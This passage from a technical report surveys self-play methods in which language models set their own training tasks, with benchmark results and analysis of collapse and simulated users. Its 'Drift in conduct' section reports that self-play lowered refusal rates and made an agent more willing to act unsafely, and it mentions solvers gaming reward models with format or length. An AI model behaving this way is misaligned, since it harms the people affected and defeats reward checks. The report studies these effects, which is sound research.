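Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others trained on problems that people had collected and checked. All the models had about 7 billion parameters and were built from Qwen2.5, some from its general version and some from its programming version. The scores are averages over three programming tests and six maths tests.

| Starting model | Practised on | Programming | Maths | Average |
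|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming version | nothing | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Programming version | 22,000 curated programming problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Programming version | 484,000 curated maths and programming problems | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Programming version | its own tasks (Absolute Zero) | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General version | nothing | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version | 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
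| General version | its own tasks (Absolute Zero) | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their best model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best model trained on curated data, but the two models had different starting points. Among models that started from the general version, the one trained on 57,000 maths problems scored higher than Absolute Zero. Training on curated problems also gave a higher score with a Llama model, 20.5 against 19.2. Curated data had a clear advantage on maths tests, which is unsurprising because Absolute Zero never trained on maths problems.

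More impressively, the skills carried over to maths. Absolute Zero's two models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths after practising only on programs they had written themselves, while models trained on curated programming problems improved by only 0.65 points on average. Predicting what a program does seems to be good practice for careful reasoning in general, even though few people would ask an assistant to do it.

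Training the setter contributed little of this gain. When Zhao and colleagues only prompted the setter instead of training it, the general version's average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell more, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the setter its earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when they allowed only deduction tasks. For this method, task variety mattered more than training the setter to find the solver's weaknesses. *Reproducing Absolute Zero*, an independent replication, is consistent with this. Its solver gained about 10 percentage points on held-out problems over 200 rounds of training, although the setter's reward stayed low until round 180.

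### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of one base model, a setter and a solver, and trains them in turns. Maths word problems don't come with a program that prints the answer, so *R-Zero* uses the solver's own answers as the reference.

The solver attempts each new problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the *label*, the answer that the program treats as correct. If *p* is the share of attempts that agree with the label, the setter receives

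$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

When five of the ten attempts agree, *p* is 0.5 and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, the maximum. When nine agree, *p* is 0.9 and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Ten different answers also earn 0.2, because *p* is then 0.1. The researchers made the reward peak at *p* = 0.5 because a solver learns from the differences between its attempts, and the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest there.

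To discourage repetition, the program groups the problems in a batch by similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in it, so a problem whose group fills a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. After training, the setter writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these problems, earning 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

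Over three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters improved its average score on seven maths tests from 42.6 to 49.1. Training the setter mattered more than it had in Absolute Zero. A solver that practised on an untrained setter's problems scored 45.0, at least four points lower than with a trained setter. With a model twice the size, the difference was 1.6 points.

The labels got worse as the problems got harder. Huang and colleagues checked them against the answers of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

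| Round | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini | Solver's maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not checked | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two checks used different samples of problems, and each assumed the stronger model was always right, so neither column is exact, and by the third round they differ by 14 points. Both columns move in the same direction, however, and by either measure more than a third of the third round's labels were wrong.

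### How a wrong label makes a task look informative

Suppose a problem's correct answer is 12, but the solver answers 14 five times, 12 three times, and gives two other answers once each. The label is 14 and *p* is 0.5, so the setter earns the maximum reward and the problem passes the filter. The solver is then rewarded for answering 14 and not for answering 12, so training on the problem makes the solver worse, even though the problem appears to be at the edge of its ability.

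An ambiguous problem can have the same effect. If the solver interprets it one way in half its attempts and another way in the rest, the setter again earns the maximum reward, although the solver may have nothing to learn from the problem.

This reward cannot detect mistakes that the solver makes consistently. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, *p* is 1, the setter gets no reward, and the filter discards the problem as too easy. Selvendran and Zhang (2026) object in *Beyond Uncertainty* that a single solver's uncertainty cannot show whether a question is easy or happens to suit the solver's biases.

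Huang and colleagues call *p* the solver's "empirical accuracy", but it is the majority answer's share of the vote. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which reuses the reward, describes it that way. The share equals the solver's accuracy only when the majority answer is right, so a setter that looks for problems where *p* is one half may not find problems the solver gets right half the time.

The reward also favours the problems whose labels are least reliable. The majority answer is more likely to be right when nine out of ten answers agree than when five do, but the setter's reward is five times higher when five agree, and the filter discards problems on which nine agree. The filter also helps by removing problems on which hardly any answers agree, many of which are badly posed. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points lower in maths and 4.5 points lower on tests of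 general reasoning.

Incorrect labels don't fully explain why the solver got worse in the fourth round. Huang and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. They suspected that a model trained only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases, a problem that researchers examined more closely in 2026.

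They also tried using one model for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. By the third round only 32.6% of the labels were correct, and the model's maths score had been falling since the first round. A shared model is probably safer in Absolute Zero because Python computes the answers, so the model's mistakes don't carry over into them.

### Language Self-Play

Neither method can handle a request such as "Write a cover letter for a job at a zoo". There is no single correct letter for a program to output, and ten attempts would produce ten different letters, so R-Zero's filter would discard the request. Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta (2025) extended the approach to such requests in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. Their work comes closest to training an agent on open-ended instructions without any supplied tasks.

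They used a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which acts as the setter when it receives a prompt telling it to write a task and as the solver otherwise. The two roles play the game

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{set}}}\; \max_{\pi_{\text{solve}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_{\text{set}},\; a \sim \pi_{\text{solve}}(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(q, a)\big],$$

where *q* is here a single request, *a* is the answer and *R* is a reward model's score for the answer. The solver tries to raise the score, and the setter looks for requests that keep it low.

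At each step the setter writes a batch of requests and the solver answers each one several times. Suppose the answers to one request score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, averaging 0.4, and the whole batch averages 0.5. The solver gains 0.2 for its third answer, which scored above the request's average, and loses 0.2 for its first, which scored below it. The setter gains 0.1 because the request's average is 0.1 below the batch's.

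The reward model therefore replaces both Python and the majority vote. It was trained on preference data, so human judgement still influences the training, but it affects the setter only through the scores for the solver's answers.

### Keeping the requests meaningful

A setter rewarded whenever the answers are bad could write gibberish, which nobody can answer well. Kuba and colleagues added two safeguards.

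One is a penalty on both roles for moving far from the original model, measured by how much more likely the trained model is than the original to produce a given text. The original model was very unlikely to write a string of random symbols, so learning to write one would bring the setter a large penalty.

This was not always enough. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that didn't help. The researchers therefore had a frozen copy of the original model score each exchange from 0 to 7. Two points are for the request, which must contain an identifiable task and be clear, specific and well structured. The other five are for the answer, including whether "this user" would understand it and like its style. Both roles receive this score on top of their other rewards, so the game is no longer purely competitive.

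Neither safeguard measures whether anyone would make the request. The penalty keeps the setter close to what the original model would write when told to invent a task, so its tasks are distributed much like a prompted setter's. The seven-point score rewards clarity, so a strange request can score well if it is clear.

Kuba and colleagues give three examples of the setter's tasks from different stages of training. After 500 steps, the setter asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects, a question a trainee teacher might ask. After 1,000, it asked for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. Three examples are too few to establish a trend, but the later two look more like attempts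 to defeat the solver than tasks a person needs done.

The solver wrote that the submarine was probably impossible but still designed one. It gave the water pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times.

### The comparison with Alpaca's prompts

Kuba and colleagues tested their models on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the original Llama model. Ties count separately, so the original model would win a third of comparisons against itself. The model trained by Language Self-Play won 40.6%. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the prompts in the Alpaca dataset, with the same reward model, won 40.9%, a difference of two or three answers. Self-play without the seven-point score won 40.1%.

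This result is weaker evidence about human-written tasks than it seems, because a language model wrote Alpaca's prompts using the Self-Instruct method. The experiment showed that a setter that adapts to the solver could match a fixed set of prompts from an earlier model, even when the setter was given no examples. It didn't include a solver trained on requests that people had typed.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from the Alpaca-trained model and continued with self-play. The win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1%, or about 18 more questions. Most of the gain came from the test's 80 conversational Vicuna questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, or 14 questions. Self-play made the model worse on another part of the test, Koala, which consists of the kind of queries people type to chatbots. Kuba and colleagues attributed the loss to the orderly, structured style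 of the setter's requests. In the terms of this report, the generated tasks had become too narrow.

### The case for dropping human tasks

The proponents' strongest argument is that a solver learns nothing more from a fixed dataset once it gets every problem right. Somebody then has to write harder problems, which takes more expertise each time. Zhao and colleagues add that people may be unable to write useful problems for a system that reasons better than they do. Chengsong Huang, quoted in VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, presented R-Zero as a way to avoid finding, labelling and curating datasets, and thus as a route to AI that is not limited by human knowledge.

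A setter that learns from the solver's results addresses the problem of a fixed dataset. The solver from R-Zero's first round scored 59% on the first round's new problems, 53% on the second's and 47% on the third's, with GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The problems got harder for this solver, although some of the drop may come from badly posed problems or from errors in GPT-4o's answers.

The evidence for adding self-play to human data is stronger than the evidence for replacing human data with self-play. The 4-billion-parameter model trained only on human-labelled maths problems did better than the version trained with R-Zero on four of seven maths tests, about the same on two and worse on one. But when Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero first and then trained on the human-labelled problems, the model scored 2.35 points higher than with the human-labelled problems alone, and the 8-billion-parameter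 model scored 3.69 points higher. None of the three groups showed a solver that kept improving through self-play after it had learned all it could from a large human dataset.

### What the rewards leave out

A program can compute all three setters' rewards without any information about *h*, the distribution of things people would ask for. Each reward measures how difficult a task is for the current solver, not whether a person would want it done.

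The rewards may push the setter away from common requests. A language model has usually seen the most examples of common tasks, such as making an email more polite, so it tends to do them well, and a setter rewarded for difficulty gains little by posing them. Selvendran and Zhang found a small effect of this kind within maths. They changed R-Zero's reward so that the setter also earned more when different solvers disagreed. The new solver scored 1.34 points higher on competition problems but 0.60 points lower on GSM8K's school problems, a drop they attributed to fewer routine problems in training.

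In mathematics and programming, this blindness usually does little harm. An answer's correctness doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted to know it, and practice on odd problems can build skills that ordinary ones need, as Absolute Zero's maths scores show. Wrong labels are the more urgent concern. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes programs that check answers as relatively strong grounding for generated tasks in these fields. For open-ended tasks, it warns that the setter and the judge can come to reinforce each other's errors.

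Open-ended requests have no such check, and a good answer depends on what the person asking wanted. If nobody would make the request, there is no such person, and the reward model's score is a guess, probably about text far from its training examples. The setter earns more reward when these scores are low, whether the answers are bad or the reward model is unreliable. Huang and colleagues themselves described dialogue and creative writing as beyond R-Zero's reach.

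Researchers in 2026 focused on the judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *G-Zero* that a solver can't improve beyond what its judge can recognize, and may instead learn to get higher scores with longer or better-formatted answers. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) make the same point about Language Self-Play's fixed reward model, and they train the judge alongside the setter and solver. The setter's reward is still one minus the judge's average score, less a penalty for repetition. A better judge would have caught the mistake about water pressure in the submarine design and given it a lower score, so the setter would have received a higher reward for that task.

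## Collapse in self-generated tasks and the methods that prevent it (2026)

R-Zero's solver eventually became worse at maths after training on self-generated problems. Researchers call it *collapse* when a model loses abilities that it had before training. Most attempts to prevent collapse have changed the reward, but Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of which tasks enter training matters more.

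### Separating the gate from the reward

Pu and colleagues used a single 4-billion-parameter model as both setter and solver. The setter writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the program's output, as in one of Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. The researchers then varied two parts of the loop separately.

The validity gate controls which proposed tasks enter the training pool. The strict version runs each task's program twice and admits the task only if both runs finish and give the same output. With the gate off, any proposal the software can parse enters the pool.

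The reward determines how the model changes in response to the tasks in the pool. A *grounded* reward gives the solver 1 for predicting the program's real output and 0 otherwise. An *ungrounded* reward uses only the model's own answers. The solver answers each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 that match it. If six of the 16 answers are 14, each of those six earns 6/16, or 0.375, whether or not 14 is correct.

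The setter's reward is one minus the solver's success rate. In the grounded version, the solver succeeds by matching the program's real output, and in the ungrounded version, by matching the output the setter claimed it would have.

| Setter's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on a toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | before training | – | 14% | 53% |
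| grounded | grounded | on | 71% | 61% |
| grounded | ungrounded | on | 67% | 63% |
| ungrounded | ungrounded | on | 67% | 60% |
| grounded | grounded | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| ungrounded | grounded | off | 0.6% | 58% |
| grounded | ungrounded | off | 0.2% | 38% |
| ungrounded | ungrounded | off | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, every version with the gate learned, including one in which neither reward used the real outputs, and every version without it fell below 1%. The pattern was the same on two related tests, in which the model had to work out a program's input or write a program.

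### How the solver comes to agree on wrong answers

Bad tasks can earn the highest rewards when the solver is ungrounded. If 14 is the most common of the solver's 16 answers, it earns the most, so the solver gives it more often next time, until all 16 answers agree. Every answer then earns the maximum reward, leaving no differences in reward to learn from. Without the gate, this took about 200 training steps, after which the solver's answers agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong.

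The gate does not check the solver's answers, so it is less obvious why it helps. Pu and colleagues' explanation is that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. When a program has one definite output, correct reasoning leads all 16 attempts to the same answer, so their agreement probably depends less on the solver's habits.

Grounded solvers failed differently. Without the gate, the setter wrote programs whose output varied from run to run. For example, a program that prints the first word in an unordered set may print "duck" once and "ball" the next time, so a solver that answers "ball" may be marked wrong even though "ball" is a possible output. Such grading errors explain why the solver would stop learning, but less clearly why it would lose the ability it started with.

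The toy language helped separate these causes. It has 15 operations on whole numbers, and every valid expression has exactly one answer. Without the gate, ungrounded solvers still collapsed, so ambiguous outputs can't be the only cause. Grounded solvers stayed near their starting level. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is sufficient without a gate, but in the toy language a grounded reward was enough to prevent collapse. They explain that the language itself serves as the gate because it cannot produce an ambiguous output. The test had only 150 problems, so the small differences between the runs that didn't collapse may be due to chance.

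With an ungrounded solver and no gate, a grounded setter unexpectedly caused collapse sooner than an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the solver reaches a consensus faster because a grounded setter writes clean, well-structured programs. But this explanation doesn't fit well with their account of grounded solvers, in which a setter with the same reward fills the pool with ambiguous programs.

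### How much a gate can leak

Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that admits some of the programs that fail its check, using the version in which both rewards were ungrounded. When the gate admitted 5% of failing programs, accuracy on the Python task hardly changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% of failing programs were admitted, but fell to 0.4% at 40%.

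The collapse did not show in a broader test score that averaged the Python task with others. At a 40% leak, that score was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. Comparing the reward with real accuracy would have given developers a warning at a 5% leak.

A solver that practises on a fixed set of tasks can tolerate more error than one trained through self-play. Pu and colleagues cite work in which such a solver kept most of its gains when up to 15% of the checker's verdicts were wrong. In self-play, bad tasks also change what the setter writes next, so errors can compound.

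Even a small leak may be risky. When the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak, accuracy after 500 steps was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% with the strict gate throughout. But the run with a 5% leak from the start did much better than 48.1%, and it is hard to see why a later leak would do more damage. Some of the difference may be variation between runs.

A strict gate doesn't keep the solver improving indefinitely. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, gained more slowly by replaying old tasks until about step 440, and then stalled. By then, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals were entering the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the setter was running out of new problems of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

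### Gates for questions that no program can check

These experiments cover only tasks that a computer can run. R-Zero's filter for word problems is weaker because, like an ungrounded reward, it relies on how much the solver's answers agree with each other.

*Learning What to Practice* adds a second condition: the most common answer must have a clear lead over the runner-up. This removes problems for which the solver gives two answers about equally often, so that the label could change if it tried again. The method also uses a separate language model to keep a list of the solver's recurring mistakes, and the setter writes new problems that target them. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 57.4% on nine maths and general reasoning tests, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero. The filter accounts for only part of that gain. The result suggests that a loop without human-written tasks can still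 be improved, although the separate model adds knowledge from outside the loop.

No check on open-ended requests is as strict as running a program. Language Self-Play instead scores requests with a frozen copy of the original model, which can reject unclear ones but shares many of the solver's blind spots. It is unknown whether a strict check would prevent collapse on open-ended requests, because nobody has a strict test of whether, for example, a request for a cover letter is valid.

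### Human examples and documents

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, a version of R-Zero that uses material from outside the loop to influence what the setter writes. The material is only 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 questions) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers gathered from the web.

Before writing each problem, the setter sees zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The setter's reward is the same as in R-Zero. The solver trains on the generated and human questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human questions.

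The examples kept the length and variety of R-Few's problems about the same. R-Zero's problems became much less varied during the first 50 steps. Their measured variety then recovered, but mainly because the problems had become far longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. Many were harder because they were wordy rather than because they required deeper reasoning.

When Yu and colleagues drew the examples from a single subject, the solver usually improved most in that subject. Developers could therefore use a small sample of real requests to steer the tasks towards *h*, the distribution of such requests, at least where answers can be checked.

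SPICE, another 2025 method, uses documents. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the setter takes a passage from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver earns a reward for matching that answer, so the label doesn't depend on a vote. The setter's reward is

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

for a valid question and 0 otherwise, where *v* is the variance of the solver's results, which is *p*(1 − *p*) if a share *p* of the attempts succeed. A question that half the attempts get right therefore earns 1, one that a quarter get right earns 0.82, and one that every attempt gets right earns 0.04.

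The table shows average scores on nine maths and general reasoning tests, as Yu and colleagues report them.

| Practice material | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Generated problems only (R-Zero) | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Questions written from documents (SPICE) | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Generated problems and 1% of WebInstruct (R-Few) | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| Generated problems and 5% of WebInstruct (R-Few) | 50.7 | 56.7 |
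| All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, 5% of the human data plus generated problems did about as well as all the human data. For the smaller model, the full human dataset was clearly better. But Yu and colleagues didn't train a solver on only 1% or 5% of the human data, so it isn't clear how much the generated problems added. Training the setter did help, as the larger model's maths score fell from 71.0 to 68.0 when they left the setter untrained.

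SPICE's lead over R-Zero is less certain than it appears in the table. *Learning What to Practice* reports SPICE scores of 50.2 for the smaller model and 53.9 for the larger, which would put the larger model level with R-Zero. SPICE needs no human-written questions, but it needs a large collection of documents. Neither comparison includes a solver trained directly on those documents.

### Reference solutions as a compass

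R-Few shows the setter examples of good tasks. *CompassPlay* uses examples that the setter never sees, and rewards tasks that would teach the solver the same things. Training on a task moves each of the model's parameters up or down by a small amount. The list of these movements depends on the *gradient*, which gives the direction that most improves the model's performance on that task. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between two gradients,

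$$r(x) = \frac{g(x) \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert},$$

where *g(x)* is the gradient for a verified solution to the new task *x*, and *g_ref* is the average gradient for the reference solutions. The reward is 1 if training on the task would push the solver in exactly the same direction as training on the references, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. As with a difficulty reward, only tasks that the solver gets right on some but not all attempts qualify.

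The product in the numerator estimates how much a small training step on the new task would improve performance on the references. Dividing by the lengths prevents a task from scoring highly just because its gradient is long. For example, if a model had two parameters and the reference gradient was (1, 0), a task with gradient (3, 4) would have a product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A task with gradient (0.8, 0.6) would have a smaller product, 0.8, but a higher cosine, also 0.8, because its direction is closer to that of the reference gradient. In single runs that were otherwise identical, rewarding the cosine gave 48.1% on maths tests and rewarding the product gave 45.2%.

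The main experiment used 32 maths problems with worked solutions as references. The setter wrote programming tasks, as in Absolute Zero. Average accuracy on three programming tests was 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. On five maths tests it was 50.4%, compared with 47.7%. Each figure averages three runs, and the maths scores varied so much between runs that the maths gain could be due to chance.

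The method also needs more processor time. A full run took 95 hours, against 71 with the difficulty reward. When both had used 69 hours, the method led by only about one point on programming and 0.7 on maths. A single run with an untrained setter scored 48.0% on maths, matching the difficulty reward. Much of the solver's progress therefore came from practising on generated programs, whatever the setter's reward.

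There was no solver trained directly on the 32 problems, although a handful of maths problems can sometimes be enough to train on.

The theorem-proving version uses less human material, since the reference for each new theorem is the solver's own verified proof of an older one. The setter sees the older theorem, so it learned to produce near-copies. Multiplying the reward by one minus the share of words the two theorems have in common reduced copying to below 0.5%. With this change, the solver proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with a difficulty reward. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 with the new reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, so the method saved computation but added few proved theorems. These results come from single runs.

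One response to task drift is to reward tasks that resemble real requests, and another is to reward tasks that improve the solver. With the second method, a programming puzzle that nobody would ask for can still score well if it improves the solver's maths. These experiments did not apply this method to everyday requests, which would require reference answers to a sample of those requests and a way to verify the solver's answers to generated requests.

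### Trying a task before setting it

For an agent that acts in a simulated world, a gate must check that a task is possible from the current state. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Alice and Bob method, in which the setter proves that a task is possible by doing it, but its setter also describes the task in words.

In a text-based household, for example, the setter first explores and finds a mug, a sink and a shelf. It declares a task, such as putting a clean mug on the shelf, and then carries it out. As it works, it marks subtasks, such as washing the mug, and the program saves the state of the world after each one. Finally, the setter submits a description of what it did.

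The solver starts from the same state as the setter, with only the description. It earns 1 if it reaches the setter's final state, and otherwise the share of subtasks it completed. The setter earns most for tasks that the solver completes half the time, plus small bonuses for subtasks and for using varied actions.

The partial rewards help with tasks the solver almost always fails. If the solver has a 5% chance of success and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 66% of the time, and it then learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. With credit for subtasks, an attempt that washed the mug earns more than one that never found it.

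When success means matching a saved state, a sensible attempt may fail if the description leaves out a detail that the setter happened to choose. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by treating similar objects as interchangeable and, in simulated phone and web apps, by comparing only the apps that the task mentions.

They tested the solvers on the human-designed tasks from three existing benchmarks. The agent for apps had 30 billion parameters, and the others had 4 billion.

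| Training | Household tasks | Science tasks | Tasks in apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-play with a prompted setter | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-made tasks were still better than generated ones in all three settings, but the gap was small for apps. The app benchmark's designers spent five months generating its data, so getting similar results without its training tasks could save a lot of work, although people still had to build the apps. Using both kinds of task gave the best results, but extra training may explain some of the gain, because the combined runs had 200 steps of self-play before their 150 steps on human-made tasks.

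Exploration seems to have been important. When the setter wrote tasks without first acting in the environment, the resulting solver scored 29.5% on apps. The score rose to 45.8% with exploration and to 59.7% with subtasks added. Without exploration, the setter also had to use the solver's most common final state as the target, so this comparison combines the effects of a better gate and a better reward.

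### Drift in conduct

Liu and colleagues point out that Explorer-Zero's checks measure whether the solver completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate. Self-play can therefore make an agent both more capable and more willing to do harm.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how self-play affected the safety of four models trained with Absolute Zero. They gave each model harmful requests from three standard collections before and after self-play, and another model judged the responses. The share of safe responses fell in all twelve comparisons, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. One of the programming models refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before self-play and only one afterwards.

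Two of the four were base models, which developers normally train further before releasing as assistants, and they gave unsafe answers to many requests from the start. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a larger drop in models that initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of training with either of two self-evolution methods, they refused about 70–75%. The drop occurred in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

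Agents that operate computers can also become less cautious. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, which practises on tasks of increasing difficulty generated from its recent failures. On 140 risky tasks, it carried out the unsafe action 39.5% of the time before this training and 55.3% afterwards. For example, the trained agent went ahead with a request it had previously refused, to insert a frightening picture into an ordinary video to scare people on social media.

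Shao and colleagues examined the self-generated programming tasks from one Absolute Zero run and found nothing unsafe in them. They then trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the correct solutions from that run. Its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. The researchers concluded that the pressure to do well at tasks, rather than the content of the data, may be a main cause of the decline.

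Shao and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that self-generated tasks weaken safety more than human-written ones. They cite earlier work in which ordinary, harmless training data also weakened safety. Training the same model in the same way on programming tasks that people wrote would show whether the source of the tasks matters.

The researchers partly reversed one model's decline in safety by training it, after self-play, on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen to teach safe behaviour. Its share of safe responses had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and this training raised it to 62.75%. The remedy relied on human supervision and an outside dataset, so it gave up some of the independence of self-play.

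A likely reason for the drift is that the solver practises only doing tasks, never declining them. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds a similar effect in agents that store records of past tasks without changing the model itself. Even harmless records mostly reinforce how to proceed, not when to hold back.

People sometimes make requests that an assistant should refuse, so these requests belong to *h*. But a setter rewarded for difficulty has no reason to pose them. If the solver always refused such a request, every attempt would count as a failure and the setter would get no reward. A gate that keeps only solvable tasks would also remove the request. Developers who want the solver to keep refusing would have to add such requests themselves and reward the refusals.

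## Language models trained to imitate users, 2025–2026

DeepMind's setters in the virtual house learned from recordings of people what to ask for. From 2025, researchers revived this approach for conversation, where recordings are plentiful. WildChat, a public dataset, contains millions of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

In a conversation, the setter is a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human, and the solver is the assistant it talks to. The simulated user has to pose a task, answer the assistant's questions, object to wrong replies, and stop at a sensible point. The user turns in a recorded conversation can't adapt to a new assistant's replies.

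### Why a prompted assistant makes a poor user

The easiest way to simulate a user is to instruct a general chat model to act like one. It imitates users poorly because its developers trained it to be an assistant, so it is cooperative, thorough and tidy. Real users type as little as they can, leave things out, rephrase and give up.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The people and the models dealt with the same agent. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of those written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, and people in 15.3%. A person might ask for help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulated customer would give a full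 name, email address, order number and date all at once.

These habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines six measures of likeness to people, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. In a small trial, describing the differences in the prompt moved one model closer to people on some habits but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6. The human customers were acting out assigned tasks, so people with real missing parcels may be even less patient.

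An assistant prompted to play a user also slips back into its usual role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) set up conversations in which the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it offered an answer about 61% of the time. Stronger assistants were not reliably better at playing the user, since the smaller GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o on three of six measures.

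### Swapping the roles

The alternative is to train a model on what users typed. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *PlatoLM*. Chat models normally learn to predict the assistant's replies, but Kong and colleagues trained a model to predict the person's messages in 20,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. A program that detects ChatGPT's writing gave the model's questions a human-likeness score of 0.67, compared with 0.84 for real users' questions and 0.12 to 0.27 for questions that ChatGPT wrote while playing a user.

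This simulator did not produce an end marker, because so many of the training conversations were short that a marker would have cut off most new ones after a round or two. The program instead ended each conversation at a fixed length.

Naous and colleagues dealt with endings and also gave the simulator a goal. They built UserLM as follows:

1. They took 384,336 English conversations from WildChat and set some aside for testing.
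2. GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote an *intent*, a general summary of what the person wanted.
3. They trained a model to predict each of the person's messages from the intent and the conversation so far.
4. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction was a signal that the conversation was over.

Suppose someone typed "cover letter for zoo job", then "shorter", then "i dont have a degree take that out". The intent might be to get help with a job application. The model would learn to produce the first message from the intent alone, the second after seeing the assistant's draft, and so on. For a conversation with *K* messages from the person, training minimizes

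$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \ln p_\theta\big(u_k \mid c,\, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1}\big),$$

where *c* is the intent, *u_k* is the person's *k*-th message, *a_k* is the assistant's reply, and the last *u* is the end signal. This is behavioural cloning, with messages in place of movements.

The researchers kept the intents vague on purpose because a simulator can't be steered towards a task without an intent, and it just repeats the details if it receives all of them.

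As in setter replay, the tasks are ones that people brought to ChatGPT, because the intents come from logged conversations. The simulated user determines only how each task unfolds. Task drift can still occur if the simulator leaves out part of what the person wanted or switches to something else.

UserLM predicted people's words much better than a prompted assistant did, as measured by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word or piece of a word. On conversations with unfamiliar users, UserLM's perplexity was 4.33, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The assistant, which was the same size and from the same Llama family, scored 21.40. UserLM also worked better when it started from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

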